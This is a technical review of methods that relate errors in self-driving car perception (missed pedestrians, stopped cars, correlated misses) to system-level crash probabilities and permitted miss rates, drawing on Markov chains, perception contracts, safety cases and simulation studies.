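A car that never exceeds one cell per step can stop within a single step, so only its last classification matters. It stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%, and correctly passes an object with probability 13/15, or 87%.

Faster cars are less likely to stop correctly when a pedestrian is waiting. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 needs all ten steps to stop, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells takes it exactly to cell 56. It must slow down at each of the first nine steps, which happens if the label is "pedestrian" or "other object". At the last step, the label must be "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, ten times too high, although their formula is right. At the corrected probability, this car would fail to stop correctly for more than nine pedestrians in ten.

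The calculation also shows that mistaking the pedestrian for another object does no harm in the first nine steps, because the car slows down for either. For this controller, only the wrong label "nothing" is dangerous early on, but an engineer who looked only at recall would treat the two mistakes as equal.

The team then varied precision and recall for a car with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian and less likely to keep driving when there was none. No setting was best for all the rules, and the team concluded that maximising either measure cannot satisfy every requirement.

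Precision is an awkward input for this kind of analysis because it depends on how common pedestrians are. The team's formula assumes that a pedestrian, an object and nothing are equally likely, which gives the first detector in the three-look example a precision of 90%. If pedestrians were waiting at only one crossing in 100, its precision would be 15%, even though it would behave the same at any given crossing. A requirement should therefore limit the false-alarm rate, which does not depend on how common pedestrians are.

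### Counting only the errors that change the plan

A single confusion matrix gives a miss at 5 metres the same weight as a miss at 45. It also counts every pedestrian in a group separately, although a car that detects one of them will stop for all. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) addresses the first problem by using a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, and the second by replacing object classes with the statements that the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian".

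They tested this with YOLOv3, a camera detector, on 85 nuScenes scenes. The chance of keeping the rules was only about 20% at a maximum speed of 1. The detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 metres, which is also 20%, as expected if the car's last observation determines the outcome. It was trained on a different dataset, so the figure is weak evidence of what a good detector could do. For slow cars, using a separate confusion matrix for each distance range roughly doubled the estimated chance compared with using one overall matrix, probably because slow cars decide in the last few metres, where detection is easier.

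The first rule is different in this paper, and as printed it requires only that the car never be in cell 56 while moving. A car that goes from cell 55 to cell 57 in one step therefore satisfies the rule, even though it drives straight past the pedestrian. If the team's software used this version, the reported probabilities are too high for any maximum speed above 1.

Badithela (2024), in the thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeated the analysis with the lidar detector PointPillars on the whole nuScenes validation set. The apparent detection rate within 10 metres depended on what was counted.

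| What counts as one test | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 1,849 of 2,907 | 64% |
| A whole distance band that contains pedestrians and no other objects | 373 of 520 | 72% |
| A patch of that band, about as wide as a car, with the same contents | 649 of 1,004 | 65% |

The 72% is an overestimate. If the detector finds a person behind the car but misses one in front, the statement "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" is still true, so the result counts as a success. Dividing the band into patches mostly removes this flaw and also matches how a planner uses the information.

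PointPillars' results, unlike YOLOv3's, hardly depend on distance. It detected 64%, 66%, 62% and 60% of pedestrians in successive 10-metre bands. The tables contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres, so they could not be used to check the requirement in the pedestrian crossing case, which applies at 50 metres.

All these figures are far below the 0.999999 or more that Badithela notes such applications often require. The main reason is probably that the simulated car's controller keeps no information between steps, whereas a real car tracks objects and would still account for a pedestrian it detected half a second earlier. When Badithela and colleagues generated random matrices with a detection rate above 99%, the chance of obeying the rules came close to 1.

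### Working back to a minimum recall

The calculation can also run in reverse, from a requirement on the car to the lowest acceptable recall r, which is closer to what a component supplier needs. Badithela's thesis chapter does this for the requirement that the car handle a pedestrian correctly with probability at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units.

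To connect the two, Badithela generated many confusion matrices, computed the probability for each, and fitted a straight line below the results. For a recall of at least 0.6, the line is 1.58r − 0.622. Setting this equal to the requirement and solving for r gives

r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The detector needs a recall of about 0.96 at a distance of 1 and about 0.71 at a distance of 5. Beyond about 6.7, the required recall stays at 0.6, because the line does not apply to recalls below 0.6. A perception team can test this requirement without knowing anything else about the car, as long as nobody changes the controller.

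These numbers are only an illustration. At a distance of 10 the requirement on the car falls to zero, so a car that never stopped would meet it. The straight line is also a crude bound. For a perfect detector (r = 1) it guarantees a probability of only 0.958, so under this bound no recall would be enough for a car that had to keep the rule 99% of the time. Since the line comes from sampled matrices, an unsampled matrix could also lie below it.

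### When the scene, the error rate or the data are different

The chain describes one unchanging scene, so it has no transition for a child who runs up to the crossing when the car is ten cells away. Including such movement would require a believable model of how pedestrians move, along with separate error rates for people who are moving or partly hidden. The computation would remain manageable. With 20 possible positions for the pedestrian, the car in the example would have 14,300 states instead of 715, which is still tiny for a model checker. The method also assumes that perception locates everything correctly and makes mistakes only in labeling.

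The second assumption is that every look has the same chance of error, whatever happened on the look before. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian 2% of the time by day and 10% of the time at night, and half of the car's approaches happen at night. The average miss rate is 6%, and a chain built on that average predicts that the detector will miss the pedestrian on three looks in a row once in about 4,600 approaches. Calculating the rate separately for day and night and then averaging the two gives once in about 2,000. Even within one drive, a detector that has just missed a pedestrian is more likely to miss them again, as the next section discusses.

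Engineers can fix the day and night problem by building one chain for each condition and averaging the results afterwards. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing a robot's sensors and software together, records error rates in a form that suits this approach, with a range of miss rates and a range of false-alarm rates for each perception system and each kind of object, appearance and environment. But each extra condition leaves fewer examples for estimating each rate.

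*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the chain to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The researchers used 11,108 images and calculated a confidence interval for the final probability. They also added a guard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong, and the aircraft then takes another. About 82% of images passed, so if the images were independent, the chance of three rejections in a row would be 0.6%. But if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next two. The paper states that the analysis requires independent images from a distribution that never changes.

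Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address two further errors in the matrices of Badithela and colleagues, which could make an unsafe system appear safe:

- **Sampling:** a measured rate is only an estimate. From 31 detections among 152 pedestrians, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 27%. It would be wider still if one person appears in several of the frames.
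- **Variation within a cell:** suppose recall is 0.75 at the far end of a distance band and 0.95 at the near end. A matrix gives the average, 0.85, but a fast car may get its only look at the far end.

Their model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the model checker uses the worst values in the range. They proved that, with high probability, the result is no higher than the true chance of staying safe. In simulated emergency braking with a current detector, YOLO11, their estimates did not exceed the true chance, but those of simpler models did. This version is preferable for safety evidence, although it covers only detectors with yes-or-no outputs.

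No interval helps if the test data come from different roads. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs x,

failure rate = Σ [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × O(x),

where O(x) is the chance of meeting x in use. A test set estimates this sum only if its images occur in the same proportions. With the miss rates above, a test set like nuScenes, in which one keyframe in nine is from the night, would give 2.9% for a car that in fact misses 6%.

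### Perception contracts

The other approach avoids probabilities. A perception contract, an idea from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, is a limit on perception errors that is tight enough for a proof that the car stays safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M. For each true state x of the car, M(x) is the set of readings that perception may produce. Let R be a set of safe states in which the car can always remain if its perception is perfect. M is a contract if it meets two conditions:

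- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in every environment considered, the actual reading is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** in every state in R, whichever reading in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the car in R.

The proof is by induction. The car starts in R. If it is in R at some step, conformance ensures that the reading is in M(x), and correctness then ensures that the next state is in R.

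For example, suppose a car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², so it needs 16.7 metres to stop. It takes ten readings a second and travels a metre between them. Beyond 17.7 metres, any reading is acceptable, or none, because the car can still stop in time if it brakes at the next reading. Between 16.7 and 17.7 metres, the reading must make the car brake. If the controller brakes whenever the reported distance is 25 metres or less, then under the contract perception may overestimate the distance in this range by up to 7.3 metres but must never miss the line.

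The contract tolerates large position errors but no misses. The Markov chain would count the seven or so earlier looks at which the car should already have started to brake, whereas the contract covers a car that has somehow reached 17 metres without braking. But the contract does not require errors to be independent or to occur at a known rate, and it holds even if every error occurs at the worst moment.

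Engineers can prove correctness by analysing the controller, but they can only check conformance on data. They collect pairs of true states and readings, fit M to them, and test whether the readings in new pairs fall inside M. The group has used such contracts to verify lane-keeping systems. However, the proof applies to real driving only as far as the sample represents it, so contracts need representative test data as much as the chains do.

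Miao and colleagues also used the idea while the car was driving. The car's true state is never available then, so they reversed the contract, using a neural network to estimate which true states could have produced a reading. The controller acts on the riskiest of these states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) does something similar by predicting the possible error of each reading.

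The team tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another car and stays in its lane, using three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With real detectors, all 45 combinations in rain or fog were unsafe, and the other nine were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. The team chose extreme rain and fog, so the failures do not indicate how often such a car would fail in normal use.

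Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance, because the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set. On new data, it was inside 91.2% of the time, while the proof requires 100%. But their results table suggests that the controller matters too. All three controllers used the same detectors and estimates, yet nine of the failures came from one controller, three from another and none from the third. As in the three-look example, the same perception system was good enough for one controller and not for another.

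A contract can also show where a system should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) refines contracts step by step for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The method describes the states and conditions in which the proof holds, and it can also find conditions, such as a low sun, that may break it. A carmaker could use these findings directly to set the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

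## From a tolerable crash rate to a permitted rate of missed objects

The Markov chain gives the chance that a car handles one crossing correctly. The car's crash rate per hour of driving also depends on how often it meets a crossing with someone waiting. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand is dangerous in a city centre but nearly harmless on a motorway.

Most methods for connecting the two rates use the same multiplication:

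crash rate = rate of perception errors × exposure,

where exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation in which the error would be dangerous. An engineer who knows the tolerable crash rate can divide it by the exposure to get the permitted error rate. The review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) writes a similar product the other way round, as the rate of triggering situations times the chance of hazardous behaviour in each. It warns that neglecting dependencies may make the analysis invalid, and much of the disagreement between the methods comes down to this.

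Sources differ on the tolerable rate to start from. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, put the accident rate of an average German driver at about one in 100,000 hours and treat this as a minimum standard. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million hours. The first figure counts accidents and the second counts failures, many of which cause no accident, but choosing the second would make the perception requirement a thousand times stricter.

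### Missed cars on the motorway

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, work through the multiplication for a car following others on a German motorway. MTBF is the mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision that kills or severely injures someone. According to official statistics, German motorways had 19,980 such accidents in 2019 over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving, or one every 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. The team, from Intel and Mobileye, wants automated cars to do 10 to 100 times better than people, so its target is at least a million hours between such accidents.

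The team estimated exposure from highD, the drone recordings of motorway traffic. They treated a moment as dangerous if the car in front was braking, or if the car behind would reach it within five seconds by accelerating at 2 m/s². When both cars travel at the same speed, the second condition covers every gap shorter than 25 metres, which includes a good deal of ordinary driving.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
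|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1 | | 0.199 |

A motorway driver therefore spends about a fifth of the time in situations where failing to see the car in front could matter. (One line of the paper gives the total as 0.176, which is the figure for the middle speed range, but the paper's results use 0.199.)

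Dividing one crash per million hours by 0.199 gives a permitted rate of 5 missed objects per million hours, or one in about 23 years of non-stop driving. The limit applies only to misses that could lead to a severe collision, so a missed car two lanes away doesn't count. Matching human drivers would allow about 40 misses per million hours.

The team left out ghost objects. In their data, a ghost object that lasts a second causes a severe collision only if another car is following within 20 metres at 130 km/h. They also assumed that the planner makes no mistakes of its own, because it obeys rules such as the RSS safe distance.

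### Seventeen frames and three misses

The team then tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from a public Lyft dataset. Three times, the detector missed a vehicle in a way that could have caused a severe crash, and these misses lasted 17 frames in total. The team divided 17 by 1.4 hours to get 12.1 errors per hour, which the paper misprints as 12.1 per second. Multiplying this rate by the exposure of 0.199 gives about one crash every 0.4 hours. The permitted error rate is more than two million times lower than the measured rate.

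Oboril and colleagues present this only as an illustration, using a single academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, so it shouldn't be read as the crash rate of a real car. The test also has problems that a better detector would not fix.

The model counts every missed frame as a separate error. Counting each run of missed frames once would give an error rate of 2.1 per hour and a crash interval of 2.3 hours. Neither count is right, because the harm depends on how long a miss lasts. The paper gives the example of a 1,000-frame recording in which a detector misses an object for 500 frames in a row, or misses it 100 times for five frames each. The model assigns both cases an error rate of 0.5, although a tracker might cover some of the short gaps and none could cover the long one. The estimate also rests on only three events, which gives a 95% interval for the expected number of about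 0.6 to 8.8.

The recordings come from city traffic because the team knew of no large public perception dataset for motorways. The team assumed that the miss rate does not depend on speed, which is reasonable only if the sensors' range exceeds the required safe distance. A test in a city provides little evidence about detection at motorway stopping distances.

The model also wrongly treats a miss and a dangerous situation as independent. They are related because a detector can only miss a car that is there. Suppose there is a car ahead half of the time, and dangerous situations, which all involve a car ahead, make up 20% of driving. Every miss then happens in the half with a car ahead, and 40% of that half is dangerous. The true crash rate is twice the model's, so the permitted miss rate should be half as high.

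Popov and colleagues, who include two members of the Oboril team, accounted for how long errors last by modeling a drive as a sequence of states. The car is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. Perception may miss a hazard at first and detect it later, after an average of 0.8 seconds when the car is driving fast between intersections and 2.9 seconds when it is driving slowly through one. If perception misses one hazard in 1,000, the model gives a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours.

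This seems to allow a far worse detector because of what the model assumes happens after a late detection. A hazard in this model is any need to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and a car driving fast between intersections meets about 170 of them an hour. Even if the car spent only a tenth of its time driving like this, it would overlook about 150 hazards in 9,100 hours. The model must therefore assume that fewer than one overlooked hazard in 100,000 ends in a serious accident. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that such rates may be impossible to measure accurately, and vary them to see how much the result changes.

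The model is more useful for setting priorities. At the same failure probability, perception failures cause the most serious accidents when the car is driving fast between intersections, so the team would improve perception there first.

### Exposure as events and exposure as time

Exposure can be a number of encounters per hour or a share of driving time, and the permitted error rate has different units in each case. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference and describes the method BMW used to develop its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

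Some dangers are short events, such as a car cutting in. For these,

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the car fails × chance of a collision × chance of injury.

Others last for a while, such as following a truck. For these,

injuries per hour = share of time in the situation × failures per hour × chance of a collision × chance of injury.

The first formula limits the failures per encounter, and the second limits the failures per hour. The motorway model is of the second kind.

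In the paper's main example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the lane. The car in front steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to deal with it. This happens once in 50 hours, a car that doesn't react always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the designers allow this scenario one death in a billion hours, the car may fail in at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

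of the encounters, or one in two million. Werling and colleagues chose their numbers for clarity rather than realism, so these are not BMW's actual limits.

The calculation can also show that no requirement is necessary. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead of it about 6 times in a billion hours, and that one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a severe injury. They accept this risk on the assumption that the car never reacts, so the permitted miss rate for falling trees is in effect 100%.

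### A safety case that reaches down to single frames

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed that safety cases for automated vehicles tended not to connect claims about the vehicle's safety to claims about the performance of its perception components. One template they cite has a top-level claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and a bottom-level claim that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

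Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills the gap with a chain of upper limits:

1. Engineers list the situations in which the car could do something dangerous. For each one, they work out which sequences of perception errors would make it do so. Salay and colleagues call the situation and its sequences together a hazardous misperception pattern.
2. For each pattern, they multiply three limits: how often the situation occurs, how likely the sequence of errors is when it does, and how likely a crash is after that.
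3. They split the second limit by perception-only conditions. These are conditions, such as lighting or the colour of a car, that make errors more likely but do not constrain how the vehicle drives.
4. Within each condition, they express the chance of the sequence in terms of the detector's error rate in single frames.

The total crash rate is at most the sum of the rates for all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. To set the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This works only if automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers, and the software's repeated relabelling of the pedestrian before the Tempe crash is a reason to doubt that.

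The fourth step also gives engineers a way to score a detector. They collect test frames from one situation and one condition, and count only the errors that belong to the pattern. Salay and colleagues call this a risk-aware performance metric. (The printed formula counts the frames without the error, but the team's results count those with it.) Earlier safety scores used hand-picked weights, whereas a calculation connects each of these metrics to crashes. Engineers can keep the same metrics when they retrain the detector, and only have to repeat the tests and recalculate the limits.

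Splitting by condition helps find weaknesses, but the template combines the conditions, weighting each by how common it is. A detector could therefore do very badly in a rare condition and still pass. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews examines whether a component that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another.

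### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues applied the template to one pattern, in which the ego vehicle fails to brake for a stopped car ahead. The detector is PointPillars, and the conditions are those of KITTI, clear summer days in a small German city. The ego vehicle travels at 40 km/h and receives ten frames a second. Its tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames.

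Under normal conditions the ego vehicle starts to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car and comes to rest 4 metres short of it. The shortest interruption in tracking that would cause a crash begins when 19.65 metres remain and the ego vehicle has slowed to about 8 m/s. If it then loses track of the stopped car and accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, which is just about the distance it needs to stop at its hardest braking. Those 0.48 seconds last five frames, and the tracker needs nine misses before it drops the car, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.

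The whole approach lasts 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, so the pattern is any 14 or more missed frames out of those 55. The temporal-logic rules lacked a threshold like this, derived from the car's brakes and tracker rather than from an engineer's guess.

The team made several cautious choices. It counts 14 scattered misses as a crash, although two separate groups of nine would do no harm. It also assumes braking of at most 2.86 m/s², less than half of what ordinary cars can achieve. But the threshold of 14 is too high if the detector has not found the stopped car by the time braking should begin, because the tracker then has no earlier detection to rely on. In that case, at the paper's speeds and braking rates, the ego vehicle can travel only another 13 metres before a crash is unavoidable, so 12 missed frames are enough to cause one.

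To get from single frames to the pattern, Salay and colleagues assume that each frame is an independent trial. If the detector misses the car in any one frame with probability p, then

chance of the pattern = Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k),

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. They used two perception-only conditions, crowded scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres and all other scenes.

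| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed it | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, at 99% confidence | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on how common the condition is | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Product | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

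The two products add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. The team assumes an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. The ego vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450 ends such an approach, an exposure of 0.0022. The team counts every occurrence of the pattern as a crash and multiplies 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ by 0.0022 to get a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 2.2 crashes in ten million frames.

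Almost 90% of this limit comes from crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better in them than in ordinary scenes. This is because there were only 67 crowded frames. The detector missed the car in three of them, and with so little data the true miss rate in crowded scenes could plausibly be as high as 0.110. The table therefore shows where the team needs more test frames, not where the detector is weak.

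### One crash in 125 hours

A detector that runs ten times a second processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 2.2 in ten million is less safe than it sounds. Salay and colleagues do not convert their limit to driving time, but it can be calculated from their figures. At 40 km/h with an intersection every 500 metres, the ego vehicle makes 80 approaches an hour. At 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per approach, that is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours.

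No company could put such a car on the road, even though few collisions at these speeds would be severe. This also covers only one pattern in good weather.

Much of the limit comes from caution about the data, and it isn't a prediction. With the measured miss rates of 0.052 and 0.045 instead of their upper limits, the same formula gives about 6 dangerous approaches in ten million, or one crash in roughly 21,000 hours. The two answers differ by a factor of 170 because the chance of 14 misses rises extremely fast with the miss rate.

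Reversing the calculation gives a permitted miss rate. If the tolerable rate for this one pattern is one crash per million hours, and there are 80 approaches an hour, the chance of the pattern must be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. Solving the formula for p gives about 0.038, so a detector could miss the car directly ahead in about one frame out of 26 and still meet the target. PointPillars, at 0.052, is not far above this limit.

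A safety engineer should be suspicious of that conclusion, which results from the 14-of-55 step. Fourteen misses in 55 frames is a miss rate of about 25%. If misses are independent between frames, a detector whose miss rate is well below 25% will almost never miss 14 or more, while one whose miss rate is near 25% will do so about half the time.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the stopped-car case with a camera detector but leaves this step out. It treats a miss in a single frame as a missed approach and every missed approach as a crash. With a miss rate of 0.23, the resulting limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or 18 crashes an hour.

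They call the assumption conservative, but at this miss rate it isn't. If misses are independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses the object in 23% of frames would reach 14 misses in about 40% of approaches, so including the step would make the result worse. The 0.23 may be far too high, because only about 0.5% of the images in Salvi and colleagues' separate test of a safety monitor contained a hazardous miss. In any case, a limit of 18 crashes an hour can't support a safety argument.

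### Misses that come together

When a detector misses a car, the cause is usually something such as the car's shape, its colour or an object in front of it, and that cause is normally still there a tenth of a second later. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes this point with a vehicle in KITTI that a detector detects for some time, misses for three time steps and then detects again.

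Salay and colleagues write that the independence assumption suits typical cars, but that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. Their template allows a different formula for each perception-only condition, so engineers could treat unusual cars separately. The case study does not do this, and the omission has a large effect on its result.

Suppose that one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector misses in every frame, perhaps a trailer with an odd load. Salay and colleagues do not calculate this case, but it takes one line. These cars alone add 0.001 to the chance of a dangerous approach, and the other 999 contribute almost exactly what they did before:

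0.999 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 = 1.1 × 10⁻³.

The limit is eleven times higher than before, and one crash in 125 hours becomes one in about 11 hours. The average miss rate would hardly reveal the problem, because it would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3% and the test's margin of error was 1.5 percentage points. One or two of the 1,479 ordinary frames would show such a car, and they would look like any other miss.

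Improving the detector's average performance doesn't help with these cars either. If it missed typical cars in only 1% of frames, the one car in 1,000 would still lead to a crash every 12 or 13 hours.

Misses can also come in runs even when every car is detectable. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models this for a car that keeps its distance from the one ahead, using a Markov chain in which the detector switches between working and failing. Suppose a detector has the same average miss rate as before, 6.7%, but after one miss it has an 80% chance of missing the next frame too. About 3% of 55-frame approaches would then contain 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, only one approach in 87,000 would contain 14 misses, consecutive or not. The paper assumes that engineers know the switching rates in advance, but acknowledges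 that they may vary with weather, traffic and light.

If nobody knows how the misses are grouped, the cautious course is to assume the worst. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do this for a car that approaches a stationary object and gets several chances to detect it in time. The car hits the object only if perception fails every time. Whatever the connection between the failures, the chance that all of them happen can't be greater than the chance of the least likely one. So

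collisions per km ≤ objects per km × the smallest single-frame miss probability.

In the example, there is fewer than one object per 100 km and the detector's miss probability in its best frame is below 0.001, which gives fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If engineers are 99% confident in each of these two bounds, they can be at least 98% confident in the resulting limit on collisions.

This worst-case limit gives no credit for repeated looks. A detector that gets 50 chances to see an object has the same limit as one that gets only its best chance. The limit is even stricter for the stopped car, because 14 misses in 55 frames are enough for a crash. In the worst case, every approach with any misses has exactly 14, so the chance of a dangerous approach is 55/14, or about four times, the per-frame miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.067, about one approach in four would be dangerous.

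With the same detector and the same measured miss rate, the chance of a dangerous approach in ordinary scenes ranges from one in 87,000 to one in four, depending only on how the misses are grouped. The permitted miss rate also depends on the grouping. For a tolerable rate of one crash in a million hours, it is 3.8% if misses are independent from frame to frame, but about one in 80 million if the detector sees each stopped car either in every frame or in none. A requirement that states only a per-frame miss rate is therefore close to meaningless. It should also limit how long misses last, or limit misses per approach instead.

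### Counting encounters instead of frames

Werling and colleagues set the limit per approach. In the blocked-lane scenario, each approach to the stopped vehicle is one trial, and its result is the distance at which a sensor first locates the vehicle accurately enough. If a sensor misses the vehicle in 20 consecutive frames, the detection distance is shorter, and the method requires no assumption about how the frames are related.

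Using a distance also avoids a crude division into hits and misses. Salay and colleagues count every dangerous approach as a crash, while Werling and colleagues calculate the collision speed. A car that detects the obstacle late may still brake enough to make the collision harmless.

The framework also avoids treating zero observed failures as proof that a sensor never fails. If a sensor fails f times in n trials, the estimated failure probability is

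(f + 1) / (n + 2).

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the estimated failure rate is 1/1,002, or about one in a thousand. One of the paper's examples misprints this as one in ten thousand. The estimate is a sensible way to allow for the odd trailer that the sensor can't detect. If one vehicle in 1,000 is invisible to the sensor, there is a 37% chance that none will turn up in 1,000 random trials, and even then the estimate would be about right.

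A failure rate of one in a thousand is far higher than the one in two million that the scenario permits, so the design has three sensors vote. The calculation then depends on whether failures are independent across sensors, rather than across frames. Werling and colleagues give several reasons why sensor failures might coincide. Radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles, and it also makes the road slippery, which increases the distance the car needs to stop.

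They handle this with a Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram of which quantities influence which others and a probability distribution for each. In the example, the stopped vehicle's angle and position and the car's own speed affect the detection distance of all three sensors. The team used fleet data to estimate how these quantities vary together. They then drew 100,000 random encounters from the network, calculated the collision speed and risk of injury in each, and averaged the results.

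The probability of a severe or fatal injury was (5.6 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 such injuries per million hours. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 0.15 per million hours across all scenarios, so this one scenario exceeded the budget for the entire system by a factor of seven.

Werling and colleagues then examined which inputs most affected the result. The car's speed mattered most, since a faster car detected the obstacle later and needed longer to stop, while more accurate brake control would have made little difference. Speeding up the sensors' response would have caused more false braking, and a lower top speed would have made the system much less useful. But the obstacle usually appeared because traffic in the next lane had stopped. The team therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, which brought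 the risk within the budget without changing the perception system. When a perception requirement looks impossible to meet, the car may need to drive differently instead.

The network can only include causes that someone has thought of. In the paper's example for one sensor, the chosen factors explain about 48% of the variation in detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If part of that noise has a cause that affects all three sensors, such as an unusual vehicle shape, the simulation will underestimate the risk. The framework can model correlated leftover errors, but Werling and colleagues say the correlation between outright failures is hard to estimate because they are so rare. They published none of the real figures for BMW's system, so outsiders can't check how far its approval depended on sensors failing independently.

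## Testing perception and driving together in simulation

Salay and colleagues had to calculate how the ego vehicle would speed up during a gap in tracking, because KITTI's recordings contain only what a human driver did. Suppose a detector misses a stopped car for one second while the ego vehicle approaches at 10 m/s. In the recording, the driver brakes at 3 m/s² during that second, so the car slows to 7 m/s and needs another 8 metres to stop. An automated car that missed the stopped car would be 1.5 metres closer to it, still doing 10 m/s, and would need 17 metres to stop at the same braking rate. Replaying the recording can't show this difference, because every image was taken from the human-driven car's position.

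Replay also hides errors that build up slowly. Qiao, Cao and Liu (2025) note in *nuCarla* that an open-loop test puts the car back in its recorded position at every frame, so small errors never add up. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a car slightly off the centre of its lane that drifts further with each decision until it leaves the road. They add that recordings contain few recoveries from such mistakes.

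A closed-loop test can show both the drift and the recovery, but the simulator has to supply the planner's input. Engineers either use a statistical model of the perception system's mistakes, called a perception error model, or generate sensor data and run the real perception software on it.

### Inventing errors to see which ones matter

A simulator holds a list of every object's true position. A perception error model removes or shifts some of the objects in this list and passes the result to the planner.

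*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) connects hand-written models of this kind to the Apollo driving software. In one test, the car followed another vehicle that the model occasionally dropped from the object list. The team varied the detection rate and the length of the gaps in detection. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

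In another test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road and the car failed even with perfect perception, so no perception requirement could have made that planner safe.

The team also imitated the Tempe crash. Apollo received the correct position of a crossing pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it treated the pedestrian as a new object. As that probability approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

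### Fitting the errors to a real perception system

Invented errors show what a planner can tolerate, but not how often a real system makes such errors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated the errors from data:

1. They replayed the sensor data from nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and recorded its object lists.
2. They matched each reported object with a labelled one, allowing up to 10 metres between them.
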